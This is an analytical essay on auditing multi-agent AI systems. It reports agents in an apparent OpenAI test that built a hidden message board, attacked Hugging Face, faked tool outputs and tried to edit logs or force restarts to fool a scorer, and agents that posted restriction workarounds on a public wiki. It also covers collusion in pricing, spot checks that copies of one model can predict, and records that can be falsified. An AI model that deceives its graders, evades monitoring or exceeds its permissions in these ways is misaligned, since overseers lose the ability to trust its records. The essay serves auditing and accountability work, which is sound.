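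OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI extended this monitoring after learning what to look for.

### Rebuilding events from two records

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, working out what had happened. They had 1.2 million entries from the board, mostly file fragments, which came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could compare what an agent told others with its reasoning and actions at the time.

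The transcripts changed what the board seemed to show. Some agents acted as coordinators and handed out hundreds of assignments, so someone who read only the board might conclude that the attackers were following orders. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model identified an assignment or a division of labour as a motive for only 25 of them, and an interest in how the test would score them for 97. (An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.)

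On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that mainly finds what the searcher already expects. The investigators could not tell from the transcripts how much was missing, so they drew messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could trace three. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six, and from a larger sample it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

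OpenAI then supplied a larger set, chosen only by whether an agent had interacted with the board. This time, the investigators linked 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set. They estimated the true share at well over 95%, although a sample of 100 can't rule out about 95%. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, the set covered a little over 90% of the activity.

Other auditors could copy this check. The payment company could draw 100 changes at random from the history of its contractor file and look for the message or e-mail behind each one. If 20 have no visible source, its message log is missing something important. But the check only compares records the auditor already has. Agents that communicate somewhere else leave no trace in either record, so they don't affect the result.

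Agents in this case had started another board in the same repository five hours before the main one, and some passed files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication in the repository, which Wijk and colleagues found plausible but did not examine in detail. They saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July, and no board messages from the ten days before it. The account of May and June therefore depends mostly on OpenAI.

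The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. An ordinary message log would have recorded those times automatically. The investigators also spent about $400,000 in computing credits, largely on having GPT-5.6 Sol read the material. That model was one of the two involved in the attack, and its analysis often favoured the agents it was reading about.

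### A readable board and a misread name

The board was surprisingly easy to read for a channel that nobody had planned. The agents wrote in clipped, abbreviated English and usually named the sender and the intended reader. Wijk and colleagues could sort about 93% of the entries by type with simple rules, and decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified. The board, together with the transcripts, became the best evidence of what the agents had done.

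The board was probably readable to investigators because it attracted agents that had never dealt with one another and had to write notes a stranger could understand. Two agents with a long shared history, such as the planner and the researcher, don't need to write so clearly. We also know about this board because it was large and stored in one place. A small channel between a few agents, or one that leaves no files, would be much harder to find, so we shouldn't expect all improvised channels to look like this one.

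Readable text can still mislead experts. The word "PHASEONE" appeared repeatedly on the board and in the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues first took it for a phase in one of the agents' large joint projects, because that fit the messages about teams, owners and deadlines. On their third visit, they learned that it was a name. The agent that founded the board had named itself after the program it was supposed to attack, and a second agent with the same task had chosen a similar name. "PHASEONE" usually meant the second agent, which sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

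The mistake could easily have affected the findings. A message that mentions PHASEONE describes a stage in a plan if PHASEONE is a phase, but may show who gave the orders if it is an agent. The investigators had the full text, and nobody was trying to hide the name from them. They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent, and could settle that only with enough transcripts to see who had written what.

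### Posts on a public wiki

Outsiders could not have found the board because the repository was inside OpenAI's own systems. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, September 2026) described about 18,000 posts that AI agents had made on public websites, nearly all on a German wiki for programmers. The agents were answering timed research questions and should have been able to read the web but not write to it. Many had the same questions as other agents, so they posted answers for one another, along with tips on getting round their restrictions.

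The wiki's administrator tried to remove the posts. At the peak, he was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents were creating about 400, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. Some agents noticed that he was working through the pages alphabetically and made backup pages whose names started with "ZZZ".

The wiki kept a public history of its edits, which became a message log by accident. Von Arx and colleagues used it to restore deleted pages, although the site does not keep very short edits and some pages are permanently lost. They could read what the agents told one another, but without transcripts they could not see how an agent used an answer or why it thought posting one was acceptable.

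It is also harder to be sure whose agents they were. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports, citing Reuters, that around half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI and that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud servers, which OpenAI sometimes uses. But anyone can pick such a name and rent such a server. A better clue is the timing of visits from internet addresses registered to OpenAI. Von Arx and colleagues date the first cluster of these visits to 21 June, and the agents almost stopped posting the next day.

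OpenAI replied that it could not respond meaningfully to findings it had not been allowed to review. It said the activity on the wiki had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack, and denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Gulf News noted in early September that OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own. The evidence that they were is circumstantial but, I think, strong, and OpenAI could settle the question with transcripts that outsiders don't have.

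The payment company can apply the lesson of both cases by listing every place where one agent can write and another can read. The list includes the contractor file, shared folders, calendars and comment fields in the accounting system. Each needs an edit history that records who wrote what and when, and preferably who read it. The list will never be complete, because some channels are hard to foresee. OpenAI, for example, did not expect its package repository to be one.

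### The same choice without any contact

Some of the agents' common behaviour in July did not spread through the board. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had started one five hours earlier. Two agents also introduced personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and Wijk and colleagues believe the second had not seen the first one's idea. The agents often immediately understood messages that seemed to the investigators to give far too little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents already shared much of that context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

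Thomas Schelling described the human version of this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to match a stranger's choice without communicating. Asked to name heads or tails, 36 of 42 people chose heads. Asked where and when they would meet someone in New York City with nothing agreed beforehand, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points. Their only advantage over the alternatives is that they stand out and each person expects the other to notice this.

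We can calculate how much a focal point helps. If everyone in a group chooses option $i$ with probability $p_i$, two members picked at random make the same choice with probability

$$P(\text{match})=\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

If two people each choose heads or tails at the rates Schelling found, they make the same choice with probability $(36/42)^2+(6/42)^2\approx 0.76$, compared with 0.5 if people chose evenly. They exchange no information and only need to be predictable to each other.

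Language models are well suited to this kind of tacit coordination because copies of one model are likely to choose the same answer without communicating. Aharon and colleagues (2026) had several open models play coordination games that researchers had already tested on people. The models often matched one another better than people did, but had trouble with some games that involved numbers or subtle cultural knowledge. Buying agents from different suppliers should make matching less likely, but perhaps not by much, since the models were trained on much of the same text.

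Unlike the private meanings that agents form by working together, this kind of matching does not depend on a history of messages, so two copies may already agree the first time they meet.

This can defeat random spot checks. Suppose the company adds an inspector agent that picks one invoice "at random" from every ten and verifies the researcher's check. Language models asked for a random number from one to ten often answer seven. If the inspector picks the seventh invoice in 60% of batches, a researcher that checks only the seventh will be caught in 40% of batches, compared with 90% under a fair draw. If both agents run on the same model, the researcher may be able to guess the inspector's choice without receiving a message. The company can easily fix this by having an ordinary random number generator choose the invoice.

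In this case, the assumption that the log is complete holds. The researcher and the inspector exchanged nothing, and even a log of every message, file and keystroke would not show why the inspector kept finding everything in order.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Suppose two roofing firms let AI agents set their prices, and each agent can see what the other charges. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) uses a standard economic model of such markets. In one version, each job costs a firm 1 unit, competing firms charge about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. We can use the model's formulas to calculate what each firm earns per potential customer.

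| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

At the high price, both firms earn about half as much again, while the share of potential customers who buy at all falls from 94% to 73%. But each firm can earn still more for a while by undercutting the other, so the high price will last only if undercutting has consequences. Suppose that after any price cut, both firms go back to 1.47 for good. Let $\pi_M$ be the profit at the high price, $\pi_D$ the profit from undercutting and $\pi_N$ the competitive profit, and let $\delta$ be how much a firm values the next round's profit relative to this round's. Undercutting doesn't pay if

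$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{\pi_D-\pi_M}{\pi_D-\pi_N}=\frac{0.41-0.34}{0.41-0.22}\approx 0.4 .$$

A firm that cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one will keep its price high if it expects the other firm to retaliate against a price cut. The firms don't need to exchange messages, because each can see the other's prices.

Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs, not language models, set prices. The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both returned to the old level over several rounds.

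In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 into a similar market to set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could see earlier prices and their own sales and leave themselves notes, but could not message each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the rival. Prices settled above the competitive level, and were higher when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. The agents' notes included concerns about starting a price war.

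GPT-4 is now several generations old, and coordination is easier in a market with two sellers and stable demand than in most real markets. The sensitivity to instructions probably matters more than the exact prices. A manager could write either version of the instructions without thinking of collusion, and an auditor who never sees them would miss one of the main causes of the price.

These agents exchange information through the prices they set. A message log would be empty, but a record of each price, when the agent set it, and what the agent could see at the time would contain the whole exchange.

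### Whether matching counts as collusion

Whether pricing agents can collude without communicating depends partly on the definition of collusion. Under competition law in the United States and the European Union, illegal collusion generally requires some agreement or contact between rivals, so a firm that watches public prices and adapts to them usually breaks no rule, even if customers end up paying more. Many economists care less about contact than about whether firms keep prices high by rewarding and punishing one another. By that standard, two pricing agents can collude without exchanging any messages.

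The earlier definition of collusion depends on what the agents' principals intended and would accept. The researcher that exploits a predictable inspector is clearly acting against the company that employs it. The roofers' agents are a less obvious case, because their owners may not have intended the high price but could be happy with it. The people who object are customers, who have no say over either agent. If the owners would accept the result, it isn't collusion under this definition, however much harm it does.

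Two agents can also charge the same price for innocent reasons. Suppose both roofers' agents quote €48,000 for the same job. They may have used the same figures for materials and wages. They may run on the same model, which favours certain round numbers. Or each may have learned that the other will retaliate if it goes lower. The quotes look identical in all three cases, but an auditor who can run copies of the agents can tell them apart fairly well:

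- If the price falls when the auditor lowers the cost of materials in both agents' inputs, costs explain at least part of it.
- If an agent still quotes €48,000 when the auditor removes every trace of the competitor, it was not responding to the competitor.
- If one agent cuts its price for a few rounds after the auditor forces the other to undercut it, and then goes back up, the two were probably keeping the price high through the threat of retaliation.

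The third result is the strongest evidence of coordination, although an agent in ordinary competition will also respond to a cheaper rival. The return to a high price afterwards is harder to explain as ordinary competition, especially if the agent refers in its reasoning to teaching the rival a lesson. None of these tests uses a message. They require the agents' instructions, the prices each one saw and a working copy of each model. The two roofers would have to hand these over separately, as competitors with little reason to cooperate.

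## Logs that agents can write to or alter

The tests for price coordination and every replay in the earlier sections depend on a record of what each agent saw and charged. If that record is wrong, careful analysis will lead to confidence in a wrong answer. The fourth premise, integrity, assumes that the log accurately records what the agents sent and did.

A log can break this premise in three ways. An entry can be false from the moment the software writes it, as when the planner's software stored the researcher's report without its caveat. Someone can change a true entry later. Or an entry can be missing because nobody wrote it or somebody deleted it. An agent's lie is a different problem. If the researcher writes "confirmed" without having looked, a log that stores "confirmed" is still an accurate record of the message.

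Linking log entries with cryptographic hashes exposes later changes and most deletions, but not entries that were false when written or events that were never logged. An auditor needs a second record, kept by someone else, to find those.

### Tool calls that were not what they seemed

OpenAI's agents produced false log entries in July 2026, during the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7%, contained tool calls that were not what they appeared to be. In one, the agent seems to run a command that prints "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST" because a different command had run instead.

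All the cases the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, and each agent's preparations were visible earlier in its transcript. The true number of cases is probably higher, because the AI model that searched the transcripts missed several that the investigators knew about. They looked for subtler or larger deceptions and found none, but they acknowledge that a good enough fake might leave no evidence.

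The agents were trying to mislead an automated scorer. Many had worked out the answer to their task by a forbidden route and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents did not alter their chains of thought and discussed the fakes openly there, which helped the investigators a great deal. An agent that expected a person to read its reasoning might be less open.

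Many agents also tried to change past entries by editing log files they could access. The investigators read transcripts recorded by a separate mechanism, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent changed these afterwards. It is slightly less certain that the message board was unaltered. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights that probably let them edit or delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that any agent did so, but can't rule it out.

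Some entries were also missing, mostly for innocent reasons. When an agent's working environment crashed and restarted, the agent lost the latest part of its transcript and its memory of that part, but any messages it had posted on the board remained. Some agents tried to cause a restart to remove evidence. They don't seem to have succeeded by 13 July, although a successful attempt would have erased some of its own traces.

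OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to contradict the 96 transcripts. Wijk's team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and OpenAI's statement does not address their count, so any reconciliation is a matter of inference. I can see three:

- The logs faithfully stored whatever the tools returned, including the false output. Nobody altered an entry, so in that sense nothing affected the logs.
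- Graders and monitors read a different log from the one the investigators received, and it shows the commands that really ran.
- OpenAI counts only attempts to pass off a false result, and not trial runs.

The first seems most likely to me. Wijk and colleagues guess that a scorer would have read transcripts like theirs, which is evidence against a separate log. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the "SPOOFTEST" entry as its monitors see it. If that entry also shows "SPOOFTEST", the log is wrong about what ran even though it is unaltered. If it shows the real command, OpenAI has a better record than the one it gave the investigators.

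### How a chain of hashes works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can find a second text that has the same code. In a hash-chained log, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},m_i).$$

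Here $m_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $h_0$ is an agreed starting value. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) is an early work on logs that reveal tampering.

This example uses the last three messages about the roofer's invoice. The four-character hashes in the table are invented; real ones usually have 64 characters. After the roofer phones, someone at the planner's supplier changes the 9:08 message from "pay the invoice" to "pay the invoice if you can confirm the account", which would shift the blame to the payment agent.

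| Entry | Hash as first stored | Correct hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 9:06, the researcher's report | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 9:08, the planner's instruction | a930 | 1d88 |
| 9:09, the payment agent's reply | 52bd | c06f |

An auditor checks the chain by recomputing the hashes from the first entry. If the supplier changed only the text, the 9:08 entry now hashes to 1d88 but the log still shows a930, so the auditor knows something has changed. A more careful supplier would also replace the hashes at 9:08 and 9:09. The altered log would then be consistent throughout, but its final hash would be c06f.

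To catch this, someone outside the supplier's control must already hold the original last hash. Suppose the software sends it to the insurer every evening. The insurer then has 52bd on file and can see that the log no longer produces that hash. The stored hash also reveals a deleted last entry, since a log without the 9:09 reply would end in a930. Anything the supplier changes before the hash is sent goes unnoticed, so a company worried about quick edits should send it more often.

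Now suppose that the 9:06 entry was wrong from the start, because the planner's software dropped the researcher's caveat before storing the report. The software computes 7c1e from the shortened text, every later hash follows correctly, and the insurer's copy matches. The chain proves that nobody has changed the entry since 9:06, but the caveat was gone by then. If the software had never stored the report, the chain would start with the planner's instruction and show no gap.

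### Who can check a record that software writes about itself

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on working agents. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a programming harness (the software that runs a model in a loop, calls its tools and records what happened). They then made aider falsify the record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed as valid in all 28 runs.

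They also examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had append-only logs, but the framework itself writes them, and the other thirteen had no such logs. They used a language model to judge each framework and required it to cite the lines of code it relied on. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that keeps an independently checkable record.

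Records can mislead without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call and stored neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of its 28 records were missing rejected calls but still looked complete. Across all five harnesses, Dai and colleagues judged that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

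Careful reading does not help much in detecting altered records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records, removing, rewriting or inventing one thing in each. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both copies could not tell the altered one from the original, so cruder tampering would be easier to spot. Readers then saw one record at a time. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming that one record in ten is altered.

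| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 18% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 29% |

Gemini caught the most changes, but its alarms are worth the least because it also suspected two clean records in five.

Missing replies were even harder to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude recognised all 14 invented sentences when asked whether the record was faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted every one as the agent's own report. An auditor who uses a model should therefore ask it separately whether the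 record is reliable.

The answer still needs checking, because the models overestimated their evidence. They had to quote the passages they relied on and say whether anything besides the agent's own words supported each one. All three models claimed such support too often, by 18 to 55 percentage points. In 74% to 91% of runs, they still named the fault that the agent had worked on, so a model can give the right answer while being wrong about how well the record supports it.

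### A second record from someone else

Dai and colleagues propose keeping a second record, a ledger written from outside the harness. A harness can't avoid sending requests to a model and acting on a computer, so they recorded both. One part of the ledger holds everything that passes to and from the model, and the other holds the programs that ran and the files that changed. A simple program then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record was invented or rewritten.

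In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It did flag missing entries in 15 of those records, but correctly, because SWE-agent had again dropped rejected calls. On an earlier set in five formats, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is less clear. It flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions named in advance, and one after the researchers added more exceptions.

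They then gave the rules to a model and asked it to invent entries that would pass. Every attempt that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record passed. After a one-line correction, the comparison caught all 50 attempts in the next round.

Another test is closer to what OpenAI's agents did. The researchers changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before it reached the model or the record of model traffic, so both received the false output. The other part of the ledger had stored the failure code that the test program returned, which exposed all 11 false passes. A similar record might have shown which commands OpenAI's agents actually ran, if the agents could not reach it.

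Whoever runs the ledger could also falsify it, so Dai and colleagues compared it with the copies kept by the company that supplied the model. All 708 stored calls matched exactly. The tests covered short programming tasks by single agents, so they don't show how well the comparison would work on a long exchange between several agents. The ledger also needs about as much storage as the records it checks.

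In the roofer's case, the researcher's transcript may already serve as a second account, but if it differs from the planner's log, the insurer still has to decide which to believe. If the researcher's software signed each message with a private key, the planner's supplier could not shorten the report without invalidating the signature, and the researcher's supplier could not later add a caveat that was never sent. A signed receipt from the planner would also show whether the report arrived.

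OpenAI's agents came up with a similar idea themselves. On 13 July, they began signing their messages after one agent posted under another's name by mistake. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents with published keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. The signatures showed that messages came from the same key holder, but nobody had verified who first claimed each name. One agent also appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The invoice company can avoid relying on unverified names by registering each supplier's key before the agents start work.

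### Authorship that survives a lost log

Sometimes there is no log to compare. Suppose the three agents write a joint report on the roofer's payment, and the company pastes it into an e-mail. Years later only the e-mail remains, and the insurer wants to know which agent wrote that the account had been verified.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* describes Implicit Execution Tracing, a method that marks the text itself to show which agent wrote each part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of each next word. Readers shouldn't notice, but an auditor who holds all the keys can score each stretch of text against them. On average, text scores slightly above zero for the key used to write it and about zero for the others. The auditor marks a change of author where a different key begins to score highest.

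This uses the same freedom of wording as steganography, but for the benefit of the auditor, who hands out the keys and corresponds to the warden in the prisoners' problem.

In texts by four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. Two existing ways of marking text, adapted to the same task, reached 74% to 84%. GPT-5-mini, which had only the unmarked text, assigned less than a third correctly. On small sets of arithmetic and school maths problems, the hidden signal did not significantly change the agents' accuracy.

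The signal is less useful for identifying which agent caused a failure. When the agents' names were removed from records of failed runs, three attribution methods found the agent at fault in at most 4% of cases. With the recovered authorship, they found it in 21% to 25% of cases, compared with 35% to 54% when the names were intact. The methods used Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model, so a current model should do better in every condition.

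The signal is harder for an auditor to tell from chance in a short message. The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of tokens, so a 16-token message has twice the noise of a 64-token passage, the length that worked best in the experiments. A message as short as "The bank details look in order" would have even more noise.

The method also assumes that every agent applies its key honestly. The paper doesn't consider agents that suppress their signal or forge another agent's, and anyone who obtains the researcher's key could write in the researcher's name. Even a genuine signal shows only who wrote a sentence, not whether it is true, when the agent wrote it or whether anyone acted on it.

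Rewriting weakens the signal as well. Translating the text into French and back reduced accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, but going through Chinese reduced it by more than five. A company that paraphrases messages to break up hidden codes may therefore erase the mark that identifies their author. It could give the paraphraser its own key, but the mark in the delivered text would then identify the paraphraser as the author, and the insurer would need the original message to find out which agent wrote it.

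## Assigning fault from a message log

Even when the insurer knows which agent wrote each sentence, it still has to decide which of the three suppliers should bear the €48,000. One argument for building AI systems out of separate parts implies that this should be fairly easy. Each agent has its own job and hands its work over in the open, so an investigator can compare each agent's input with its output. A single large model that did the whole job would have no such handovers to inspect.

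### The argument from explicit interfaces

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the general case before today's language models existed. He proposed building advanced AI as a collection of services, each developed for a bounded task, instead of one general agent. He conceded that neural networks are opaque and may stay so, but argued that developers can choose what information each component receives, monitor what passes between components, and test each one separately. If the other components rely on one component for a particular ability, every use of that ability shows up as a call to that component. For example, if only one tool can look up bank accounts, every real check by the researcher agent leaves a call to that tool.

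Drexler was writing about safety, not about who should pay for a failure. To support a claim about fault, his argument needs four premises:

1. Each agent behaves in the assembled system as it did when someone tested it alone.
2. Whatever one agent contributes to another's work passes through the interface between them.
3. An outsider can tell from what passes through whether the sender did its job.
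4. The failure began inside one agent, not in the way the agents combined.

In the naming-game experiment, tests of single agents could not predict what a group would settle on, which counts against the first premise. The planner passed on a new account number through the contractor file without sending a message, which contradicts the second. Drexler himself qualified the fourth, warning that coupled services might develop risky, unintended agent-like behaviour and calling for further study of how to avoid it.

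Hidden content threatens the third premise, and here Drexler has a partial answer. No code, however clever, lets a component pass on something it never knew. In the notation of information theory, if a secret $S$ can reach the researcher only through its inputs $X$, then its message $M$ satisfies

$$I(S;M)\le I(S;X).$$

If the researcher never receives a rival contractor's prices, the right-hand side is zero and no code can carry those prices to the planner. This protection doesn't require the company to read any messages. But withholding information doesn't help with the roofer's payment, because the researcher inevitably has information about whether it checked the bank details.

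Drexler also argued that collusion is fragile, and that it becomes harder when it needs many participants, when any one of them can spoil it, when they have different histories and aims, and when each decision is a one-off that the others mostly can't observe. The payment system meets few of these conditions. Two agents are enough to get a bad invoice paid, they have dealt with each other several hundred times, and the researcher can see which invoices go through. The difference in suppliers is the only feature that makes collusion harder here.

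One of his remedies looks promising, though. He suggested running fixed copies of a system without memory, so that each decision stands alone. In the experiment by Dineen's team, a receiver without its history performed almost at chance, which suggests that removing memory would disrupt meanings that agents develop through use. It would not affect a code that both agents had learned in training. A planner without memory would also lose useful information, such as which contractors had changed banks last month.

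If a single model had checked, approved and paid the invoice, there would be no messages between agents, and the company would lose the 9:06 report, which is evidence even though it is ambiguous. But a single agent still leaves a transcript, and its tool calls would show whether it had looked up the account. The company would also know which supplier to complain to. It now has to use the message log to settle a dispute that arose because it bought the three agents from different suppliers.

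Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on the comparison, because 44 of their 220 failed runs came from SWE-agent, a single agent with separate modules for planning, coordination and tool use. Their investigating agent identified the faulty module in 64% of these runs and the faulty step in 30%. For the two systems with several agents, it identified the faulty agent in 67% of runs and the faulty step in 31%. These rates are nearly the same, although the single agent had programming tasks and the others mostly had general questions. The earlier results showed a much larger effect from including each component's inputs in the record.

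So dividing the work may do little to help assign fault unless the records are good, and free-text messages may even make it harder. Chen and colleagues point out that older methods of finding software faults assume discrete states and largely predictable components, whereas agents describe their actions to one another in ambiguous language. Raza and colleagues say that randomness in a model's output makes tracing and compliance audits harder.

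### The case against each supplier

The four log entries look the same in every version of the roofer's case. The table shows what claim they seem to support against each supplier when one of the assumptions behind the log is false.

| What went wrong | Researcher's supplier | Planner's supplier | Payment agent's supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: "look in order" meant "not checked" | A misleading report | Approval of a report that stopped short of "confirmed" | Nothing |
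| Cause: the payment agent had already scheduled the transfer | A wrong report, which cost nothing | Nothing | Nothing, though its setting caused the loss |
| Completeness: the planner changed the account number at 9:07 | A wrong report, which was in fact right | Nothing, though it entered the number | Nothing |
| Integrity: the planner's software cut the caveat | An omission that never happened | Nothing, though its software cut the caveat | Nothing |

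Every row of the log contains something that counts against the researcher, because it was the only agent to make a statement about the bank details that could later prove false. The payment agent only reported that it had paid, and the planner mostly relayed messages. An insurer that relies on the log will therefore tend to blame the agent that made a factual claim. Suppliers could respond by having their agents write "no issues noted" instead of saying what they checked, which would leave the next auditor with even less evidence.

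An unaltered log does support some narrower claims. It proves that the researcher sent those words at 9:06 and that the planner sent an instruction two minutes later. In the second row, the company could also show that the researcher's supplier delivered a wrong report. The company might be entitled to a refund for that check, but not to the €48,000, since the money would have gone anyway.

A harmless-looking message doesn't clear its sender. How far a message $m$ should change the insurer's view depends on how much more likely it is in one case than in the other:

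$$\frac{P(\text{skipped}\mid m)}{P(\text{checked}\mid m)}=\frac{P(\text{skipped})}{P(\text{checked})}\times\frac{P(m\mid\text{skipped})}{P(m\mid\text{checked})}.$$

Suppose the insurer initially thinks the researcher is equally likely to have checked the account or skipped the check. If, as far as the insurer knows, the researcher would write "the bank details look in order" 80% of the time in either case, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds stay even. A record of tool calls is much stronger evidence. If the lookup is missing from 98% of the records where the researcher skipped the check and, because of lost entries, from 2% of those where it checked, a missing lookup moves the odds to 49 to 1 that the researcher skipped the check.

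The receiver isn't necessarily at fault just because the sender seems innocent. The planner read a bland report and then approved a payment to a stranger, but that doesn't show it was careless. It may have known from the wording that nobody had checked, and taken the risk because payment was due. It may have believed the report, which is a fault only if its job included checking the researcher's work. Or its approval may have had no effect on the payment. The researcher's message is the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, the insurer needs the planner's past decisions, the contract that describes its job, and a replay of the payment agent.

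### Logs under the EU AI Act

The law may already require the company's suppliers to keep what an auditor needs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system might present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. After a postponement in 2026, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

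Article 12 does not define an event, and it sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The article does not mention messages between agents or what they mean. A message that leads to a dangerous act arguably belongs in the log as an event relevant to identifying a risk, but a provider would seem to comply by storing the sentence about the bank details with its time and sender.

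*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems share high-risk work, logging inputs, outputs, times and tool calls is not enough to comply with Article 12, because many serious failures come from confusion about roles and delegation. It proposes also recording when authority passes from one party to another, the system's claimed and actual roles, and who owned the final decision. Of these additions, the record of claimed and actual roles comes closest to showing what an exchange meant. But this is one proposed interpretation of Article 12, and it concerns people working with AI, not agents working with one another.

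Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep them under their own sector's rules. Each party has to keep only the logs under its control, so in a system with three suppliers, nobody has to hold the whole record. Six months is long enough for a roofer who phones after two weeks, but it is tighter for an auditor trying to work out a private meaning from old reports, because a company with 50 invoices a month would have about 300 left to compare.

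An agent that pays contractors probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but a system that decides on loans to individuals usually is. In one of the loan experiments, the model signalled applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. A lender could store every summary and decision and still have no record of why the tone varied.

### Disclosure and presumptions in product liability

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on compensation for defective products. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss of data not used professionally. The payment company therefore can't claim under the directive for a transfer to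 the wrong account, and has to rely on its contracts and on other national law.

We can see how the directive treats messages by imagining that the three agents instead run the heating in a private house. One reads the sensors, another plans, and a third works the valves. The sensor agent reports that the pressure "looks in order", the planner tells the valve agent to raise it, and a pipe bursts and ruins the floor.

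The owner has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, each supplier she sues has to disclose the relevant evidence it has. Courts limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. They can also require a supplier to present its evidence in an "easily understandable manner", if the cost and effort are proportionate.

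That is the closest either law comes to requiring an explanation of what a message means, but it concerns how a supplier presents evidence. A supplier could comply by turning its data files into plain English, and a message such as "the pressure looks in order" is already in plain English. The text also refers to evidence that a supplier has at its disposal, so it isn't clear that a court could use it to make a supplier rerun its agent with a different message.

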